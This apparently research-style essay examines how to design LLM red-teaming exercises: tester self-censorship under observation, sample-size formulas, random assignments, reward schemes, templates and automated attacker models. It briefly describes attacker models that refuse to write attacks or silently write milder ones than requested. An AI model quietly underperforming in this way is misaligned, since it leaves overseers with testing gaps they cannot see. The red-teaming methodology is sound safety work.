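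Randomly assigning testers to work in private or under observation would help distinguish reluctance from ignorance, which no existing log can do. On average, the two groups would contain equally many people who know how to write a phishing email or a slur in Bengali. If private testers with free topics make twice as many attempts at hate speech as observed ones, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. The audience would be the cause, whether it stopped the observed testers from sending such attacks or from thinking of them.

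When testers choose their own topics, the main outcome is the share of attempts that fall in a sensitive category. People who don't know which group a tester was in should classify the attempts. They should see only the tester's messages, because a model's refusal could affect how they classify an attempt. They should also record the total number of attempts, since the share would stay the same if an audience reduced every category equally.

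When the organiser assigns topics, the share of attacks on each topic is fixed, so the test has to measure how testers carry out the assignment. They might decline it, send a mild version or give up after the model refuses once. If observed and private testers do equally well on assigned topics but differ when they choose their own, a company could assign topics and let everybody use their own name. If observed testers soften their assigned attacks, assigning topics won't be enough on its own.

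The organiser should choose the sensitive category before seeing any results, because testing 20 categories at the usual 5% threshold would produce, on average, about one "significant" difference by chance alone. A separate group could rate how embarrassed they would be to type attacks from each category, and the organiser could combine the few highest-rated categories into one main outcome.

An experiment on crowdworkers would probably understate the effect on employees, because a crowdworker rarely meets the manager again. The observed testers would also face both a manager and their peers, so the experiment could conflate their effects. Later experiments could separate the two, though there would be less reason to run them if the combined audience made no difference.

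### How many testers it would take

Suppose that private testers put 10% of their attempts into the sensitive category and that an audience cuts this to 5%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of attempts needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 432.

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person aren't.

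Kaur's correction accounts for this by multiplying the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per tester and ρ is the similarity between one person's attempts. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8, and the experiment needs about 2,074 attempts from 104 testers in each group. Nobody knows the right value of ρ, so it's worth checking how much the required sample size changes with it.

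| Attempts per tester | Testers per group if ρ = 0.1 | Testers per group if ρ = 0.2 | Testers per group if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 121 | 156 | 225 |
| 10 | 83 | 121 | 199 |
| 20 | 63 | 104 | 186 |
| 50 | 51 | 94 | 178 |

Recruiting more testers helps much more than having each one work longer. At a ρ of 0.2, going from 20 attempts per tester to 50 reduces the number of testers needed per group by only ten, and makes each tester's work two and a half times as long. Ten attempts each may be the best choice, especially for unpleasant topics. A pilot with a few dozen people would give a rough estimate of ρ before the organiser sets the sample size.

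Twenty attempts could also take more than three and a half hours at the pace of participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, who averaged 6.7 exchanges with the chatbot per attack and made about four attacks in 45 minutes. Anthropic's crowdworkers were much faster, completing at least ten conversations an hour.

With 104 testers in each of its four groups, the whole experiment would need 416 people and 8,320 attempts. At $20 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid its Upwork testers, wages would be about $17,000 to $30,000, depending on which of those two speeds is more typical. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for its 2022 dataset. Staff time would add a lot, but money can't be the main reason nobody has done this. An organiser on a tight budget could begin with the two free-topic groups, the ones that show what people avoid.

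A study of this size could not detect smaller effects. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 770 testers per group. But a fall that small hardly matters for safety. In an exercise of 1,000 attempts where 5% of attacks in the category succeed, it lowers the chance of finding the weakness only from 99% to 98%.

Rare categories are a more serious problem. If an audience halves a category's share of attempts from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of finding the same weakness drops from 39% to 22%, but detecting the change in share would take about 1,120 testers per group. This is another reason to combine several sensitive categories into one outcome, even though the combined figure can hide a sharp fall in one of them.

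Few companies have 200 red-teamers, let alone 400, but they could have each tester work one session observed and another in private, in random order. Comparing each person's two sessions would control for how bold or squeamish they naturally are. With ten attempts in each session and a ρ of 0.2, about 35 testers would be enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5%.

That number is based on everyone reacting to an audience to a similar degree, and the test would need more people if a few react strongly and the rest don't care. Testers may also guess what the organiser is studying after experiencing both conditions, or use up their best ideas in the first session. Still, a company might learn more about its own red team from 35 employees with careers at stake than from 200 crowdworkers.

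## Assigned tasks, rewards and automated attackers

Hiding testers' names might make them willing to try more kinds of attack. Organisers can also change coverage directly by telling testers what to attack, rewarding them for variety, or having software write the attacks.

### Random assignments

STAR, the exercise at Google DeepMind, gave testers unusually detailed assignments. Before each conversation, software generated instructions with up to five parts:

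- a rule for the tester to make the model break, such as the one against promoting hatred
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- a use to imitate, such as looking up information or seeking entertainment
- a topic
- a group to target, defined by race, gender or both, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

Testers picked the topic themselves, and the software chose everything else at random. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 dialogues this way, or about 37 each.

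Weidinger and colleagues report an even spread of attacks across the target groups, except for the few groups from which they couldn't recruit enough people. When software picks targets at random, attacks are spread roughly evenly unless testers refuse or ignore some assignments, so the result suggests that testers followed the instructions, but not that they tried equally hard on every assignment. The comparison with earlier exercises wasn't an experiment, so nobody knows what the same people would have attempted if they had chosen for themselves.

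Random assignment also makes it easier to see where a model fails. In STAR, neither the race nor the gender of the targeted group alone made a significant difference to how often testers succeeded, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers choosing their own targets might not have attacked these groups often enough to reveal this difference.

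Weidinger and colleagues think specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such specific instructions, and suggest giving them the assignment as a starting point. For example, a chemist who notices something odd in the model's answer should be free to pursue it, even if the assignment was about something else.

### Whether an instruction works as an excuse

A tester who decides to write a racist message may worry that readers will blame them for the idea, but a tester who was assigned the task can attribute the idea to the organiser. STAR's instructions encouraged this by acknowledging that the work might involve "saying things that are objectionable or offensive" and thanking testers for doing it despite the discomfort. The assignment protects testers from blame only if people who read the log can see it, so organisers should store each assignment next to the attack.

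There is some indirect evidence that permission helps. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, asked 91 groups of students for ways to reduce traffic congestion. Each group had 20 minutes and five members, one of whom only took notes. The groups differed in what else the researchers told them:

| Extra instructions | Ideas per group, United States | Ideas per group, France |
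|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Say anything, but don't criticise | 23.7 | 18.3 |
| Say anything, and do debate and criticise | 24.8 | 21.0 |

Groups given permission to criticise produced about 25% more ideas in the United States and 35% more in France than groups given no extra instructions. Nemeth and colleagues suggest that permission may have made people less afraid of being judged, or that doing something normally considered rude may be liberating. They favour a third explanation, that disagreement stimulates thought.

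However, the groups with permission to criticise also heard that having many ideas is the best way to find good ones, and that they shouldn't be afraid to say anything that came to mind. Groups that weren't allowed to criticise heard the same encouragement and produced almost as many ideas. In both countries, the difference could easily be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the general encouragement, which any red-team organiser can give.

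Even with encouragement, the students didn't voice every idea. Afterwards, they wrote down the ones they had kept to themselves. In the United States, members of the debating groups listed more of these than members of groups with no extra instructions, perhaps because they had thought of more ideas in total. Organisers could do the same at the end of a session to get at least a partial list of the attacks that testers thought of but didn't mention.

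Research on devil's advocates, people appointed to argue against a group's view, seems to count against assigning attacks. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment in which people used computers to discuss compensation for an injury, and all favoured a low sum. Some then read arguments for a high sum from a person who apparently believed them, and others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, but those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

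In a second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. People came up with more and better solutions to a management problem after hearing the sincere dissenter than after hearing any of the devil's advocates, even the one known to agree with the position the experimenter had assigned. Nemeth lists red-teaming among several role-playing methods that often lack authenticity.

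These experiments measured the effect on listeners, though. The dissenter was an accomplice typing from a script, so the results can't show whether people think of weaker arguments when someone assigns them a position. They are more relevant to what happens after an attack, when engineers might dismiss a finding because the tester was only following instructions. But unlike a devil's advocate, who has only arguments, a tester can show the engineers the harmful output, which is the same whether or not the tester was sincere.

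Assigned dissent can sometimes help too. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Appointing a devil's advocate made groups less likely to persist with a losing choice, but only if their members had disagreed beforehand. If red teams are similar, organisers would do better to use assignments alongside varied recruitment than in place of it.

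### Signs of half-hearted attacks

A reluctant tester can comply with an assignment by sending a mild request, accepting the first refusal and moving on. If each message has a 1% chance of producing the target failure, a tester who sends 15 messages has a 14% chance of success, while one who stops after five has a 5% chance. The log counts each conversation as one attempt, so coverage looks the same.

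STAR's instructions encouraged 10 to 15 turns but let testers decide when to stop. Conversations averaged 16.4 turns, so testers as a whole weren't rushing, though length varied a lot (the standard deviation was 11.3). Neither figure shows whether people gave up sooner on hate speech than on, say, medical misinformation.

Someone with the full data could check this by comparing turn counts across rules. The software assigned rules at random, so the people who worked on hate speech should have been as patient as those who worked on other rules, and a large difference in turn counts would have to come from the task itself. That difference still wouldn't prove reluctance, because a conversation can also be short if the tester succeeds quickly.

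A better measure would use only conversations in which the model refused, and count the messages the tester sent after the first refusal. People who don't know the tester could also rate how forceful the attack was compared with its assigned level. If testers assigned a "high" level typically send polite questions about one group and aggressive demands about another, they are probably uncomfortable attacking the first group. But they might instead know fewer ways to attack it, and only the comparison between observed and private testers proposed earlier would show which explanation is right.

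Requiring a minimum number of messages wouldn't help much, because a tester can pad a conversation with small talk. Organisers could instead ask testers to choose a reason for stopping, such as "I succeeded", "I ran out of ideas" or "I didn't want to continue". Some won't answer honestly, but those who do will show organisers which attacks to give to somebody else.

### How many attempts each category needs

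An organiser who assigns attacks has to decide how many each category should get. If attacks succeed at a rate s, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − s)^n. To have confidence c of seeing at least one failure of the model, the organiser needs this chance to be no more than 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − s).

(The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − s) is negative.) For 95% confidence and a success rate of 2%, the formula gives 148.3, so the quota is 149 attempts.

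| Success rate (s) | Quota for 80% confidence | Quota for 95% confidence | Quota for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 80 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |

The organiser doesn't know the true success rate in advance, so s should be the lowest rate that would be worrying, which depends on the harm. A 1% success rate may be tolerable for attacks that make a model insult users, but it isn't for attacks that get usable help with a bioweapon.

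Filling quotas can take many hours of testing. STAR's testers spent 1,614 hours on their attacks, or nearly 12 minutes per dialogue. At that pace, 149 attempts take about 29 hours, and the same quota in each of 20 categories takes about 575. If the organiser also wants a separate answer for each of five languages, the total rises from 2,980 attempts to 14,900. Weidinger and colleagues likewise point out that to get reliable results for every pair of values, the sample has to grow with the product of the numbers of values.

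When there are many categories, a 95% chance of finding a weakness in each one also means a much lower chance of finding weaknesses in all of them. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in each of 20 categories, 149 attempts per category give only a 36% chance of finding all 20 weaknesses. Raising that chance to 95% takes 296 attempts per category.

Kaur's correction for attacks by the same person raises the quotas further. If each tester makes ten attempts and ρ is 0.2, a quota of 149 becomes 418 attempts by 42 people. If each tester makes three, 209 attempts by 70 people would be enough.

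### Rewards for breadth

Organisers can also let testers choose their own attacks and pay them to try a wide range. Weidinger and colleagues warn that testers with open-ended instructions tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewarding easily identifiable harms makes this worse. The points and time limit at DEF CON seem to have had that effect.

Singapore's challenge on cultural bias tried to counteract this. IMDA wanted both breadth, meaning successes in different categories, and depth, meaning many successes in the same one. On top of the three points for a success with a single prompt, testers could earn several bonuses:

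- five points for succeeding in at least four of the five categories
- five points for every five successes in one category
- ten points for every ten unique successes by a team

The bonus for breadth was worth very little to a productive team. Suppose a team had 50 successes, all unique and each with a single prompt. If all 50 were about gender, the team would get 150 points for the successes, 50 for depth and 50 for uniqueness, or 250 in total. Spreading them evenly over the five categories would add five points for breadth, an increase of 2%. Once a team had succeeded in four categories, it got no further reward for returning to the one it liked least.

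Testers in Singapore nevertheless spread their submissions fairly evenly over the four main categories. The instructions repeatedly asked for breadth, and the testers were experts who had helped choose the categories, so they may have needed little financial or competitive incentive. Crowdworkers in a hurry might have responded more to the points.

Points for short attacks may have had a stronger effect. About 86% of the accepted successes took only one prompt. The models may have been easy to break, but a tester who needed a fourth prompt would have earned nothing, and so had good reason to start over with a different attack.

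The organiser could strengthen the incentive for breadth by giving fewer points for later successes in the same category. For example, the first ten successes in a category could earn three points each, and any after that one point each. The team with 50 successes about gender would then get 70 points, while a team with ten in each category would get 150.

Even this scheme gives testers a reason to avoid categories where attacks usually fail. Someone who makes 100 serious attempts to elicit hate speech and always fails produces useful evidence of safety, but earns no points. It would be fairer to give points for every serious attempt until the category reaches its quota, and add a smaller bonus for successes. A reviewer would have to check that the attempts are serious, or testers could fill the quota with feeble ones.

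Google's Adversarial Nibbler, a public exercise for finding harmful output from image generators, used other incentives. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, report that the first round attracted nobody from Africa. For the second, the organisers held events in Ghana and Nigeria, set themed challenges, rewarded participants for reaching milestones and kept a public leaderboard that showed pseudonyms. About 75% of the 111 participants in this round came from sub-Saharan Africa, and they contributed slang, local stereotypes and fears that the first round had missed.

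The organisers changed recruitment and incentives together, so the results can't show whether the themes and milestones made a difference. Recruitment probably mattered most. Naming a theme doesn't guarantee that many people will take it up. One theme was writing prompts in local languages, but only 127 of 3,716 prompts (3%) used an African language.

### Templates and separate teams

A template can make an unpleasant attack easier to write. IMDA gave testers a request for a job reference with blanks for the candidate's name, gender, profession and characteristics. Testers could change one detail and see whether the model's answer changed. Someone who would hate to write a sexist message may be willing to replace a man's name with a woman's.

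Templates also make it easy to produce near-duplicates. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues complained that many prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection of attacks, differ only superficially. To discourage this, IMDA told its graders to give lower scores to teams that used only fill-in-the-blank prompts.

A badly designed template can also repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. Some testers in Singapore made the model choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA noted that the model might be picking whichever group came first, so such a template should present the groups in both orders.

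Another option is to give the most difficult topics to a separate team of volunteers. Its members would all be writing similar material, so nobody would stand out for writing something vile. Diehl and Stroebe found weak evidence that people hold back more when singled out, so this might help. A separate team would also spare colleagues who declined the topic from reading the results.

A small team's chance of finding a weakness is limited, however, because its members' attacks will resemble one another. If k testers share N attempts, Kaur's correction counts these as N / (1 + (N/k − 1)ρ) independent attempts, which never exceeds k/ρ however large N becomes. With eight testers and a ρ of 0.2, the limit is 40, which gives at most a 55% chance of finding a weakness that 2% of attempts expose. To raise that limit, the organiser would need to recruit more people, replace members regularly, or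 find a way to make their attacks less alike, rather than make the eight work longer.

### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is usually an AI model that writes attacks on another model, often using earlier results to choose what to try next. It isn't limited by embarrassment or career concerns, and it can make thousands of attempts in the time a human team makes a few hundred.

People disagree about whether automation improves coverage. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that human testers are slow and may overlook some kinds of attack. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites researchers who consider human input indispensable because automated tools have limited creativity and coverage. Both views can be right, since software is good at trying many variations within a category of attack, but that doesn't help with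 a category it has never been told to try.

Recent work tends to measure coverage in ways that favour automated attackers. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a system that attacks AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its measure of coverage is the number of combinations of risk category and attack strategy in which attacks succeed, and this number keeps growing as the system generates more attacks. The measure is useful, but the system's designers chose the categories and strategies, so the system could succeed in every combination and still miss a harm they hadn't listed.

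The coverage score in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) is the number of threat categories, out of six, that the attacks reach. A system could get the maximum score while aiming 95% of its attacks at one category, if it reached each of the others at least once. The share of attacks aimed at each category would be a much better measure of how thorough the testing was.

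Automated attackers can also end up repeating a narrow range of attacks. If training rewards only success, an attacker has the same incentive to keep using whatever works as a person competing for points. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several methods that also reward attacks for being new or different from past ones. It recommends tracking how attacks are distributed as well as how often they succeed.

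The choice of attacker also makes a big difference. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested AI models on breaking into the same deliberately insecure computer system, over 400 runs in total. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs but relied on a strategy that might miss attacks involving several services at once. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in only 56% but took a different route in 98 of its 100 runs. An organiser who chose by success rate would pick Gemini Flash-Lite and might get poorer coverage. These models are fairly weak by late 2026 standards, and breaking into a computer isn't the same as provoking hate speech, but a similar trade-off could well arise in both tasks.

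Many automated attackers use models whose developers trained them to refuse harmful requests, so they may refuse to write some attacks. They seem most likely to refuse in the categories that people also find objectionable, which would leave the same gaps in testing. A refusal appears in the log, unlike a person's silent decision to skip an attack, so the organiser can count refusals by category and switch to another model or a human tester. A model might also write a milder attack than the organiser requested without indicating it, which is as hard to spot as when a person does it.

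A gap can also come from a technical fault. In the computer break-in tests, Claude completed fewer runs than it could have because the researchers' software didn't retry when the service was overloaded. Anyone looking only at the number of completed attacks might have mistaken this for reluctance.

Automated attackers depend on people to decide what to attack. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that experts from different fields need to supply the first examples and principles before anyone can train a good automated tool. According to *PersonaTeaming*, earlier methods mostly widened coverage across predefined categories and styles of attack, without accounting for what kind of person the attacker was supposed to be.

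It therefore makes sense for software to fill most of the quotas, especially in categories that many testers decline, while people look for harms that aren't on the list. Weidinger and colleagues suggest a similar split, in which software works through combinations of instructions and people decide which risks to explore. Human testers should still make some attempts in every category, because otherwise nobody would notice if the software's attacks all missed the same thing.

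### Who writes the list

Assignments, quotas, bonuses and automated attackers all need a list of categories, and the person who writes it may be as reticent as any tester. A manager who would be embarrassed to discuss sexual content in a meeting can leave it off the list. The testers will then cover the remaining categories evenly, and the final report will not show that one is missing.

There is no direct evidence of how often this happens, but there is evidence that people rarely question a list once it exists. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that researchers who reused a dataset usually accepted its definitions of harm. Some also filtered prompts with existing safety software, which added its developers' definitions. One researcher considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list, but that reasoning holds only if the list is complete.

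Outsiders can't always check what testers were assigned to attempt. STAR's rules came from a company policy, and Weidinger and colleagues describe its three broad areas but don't disclose the full set of specific rules. A reader can see that the policy covers sexually explicit content, for example, but not which kinds the testers had to try to elicit.

Researchers can instead draw up the categories after seeing what people do. One researcher in the interviews had collected real users' attempts to provoke a chatbot and sorted them into six types of risk, whereas another had started with 22 categories. Sorting afterwards can reveal harms that nobody expected, but the researcher still decides what counts as a type and might put an embarrassing harm under "other".

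Organisers can also reserve some attempts for attacks that don't fit any category on the list. Suppose an exercise of 1,000 attempts sets aside 100 for this, and ten of them fall in a category that the list omits. If attacks there succeed 5% of the time, the team has a 40% chance of finding the weakness, compared with no chance if it follows the list strictly. But testers can't justify these attacks by saying they were assigned, so hiding testers' names is most likely to be worthwhile here.
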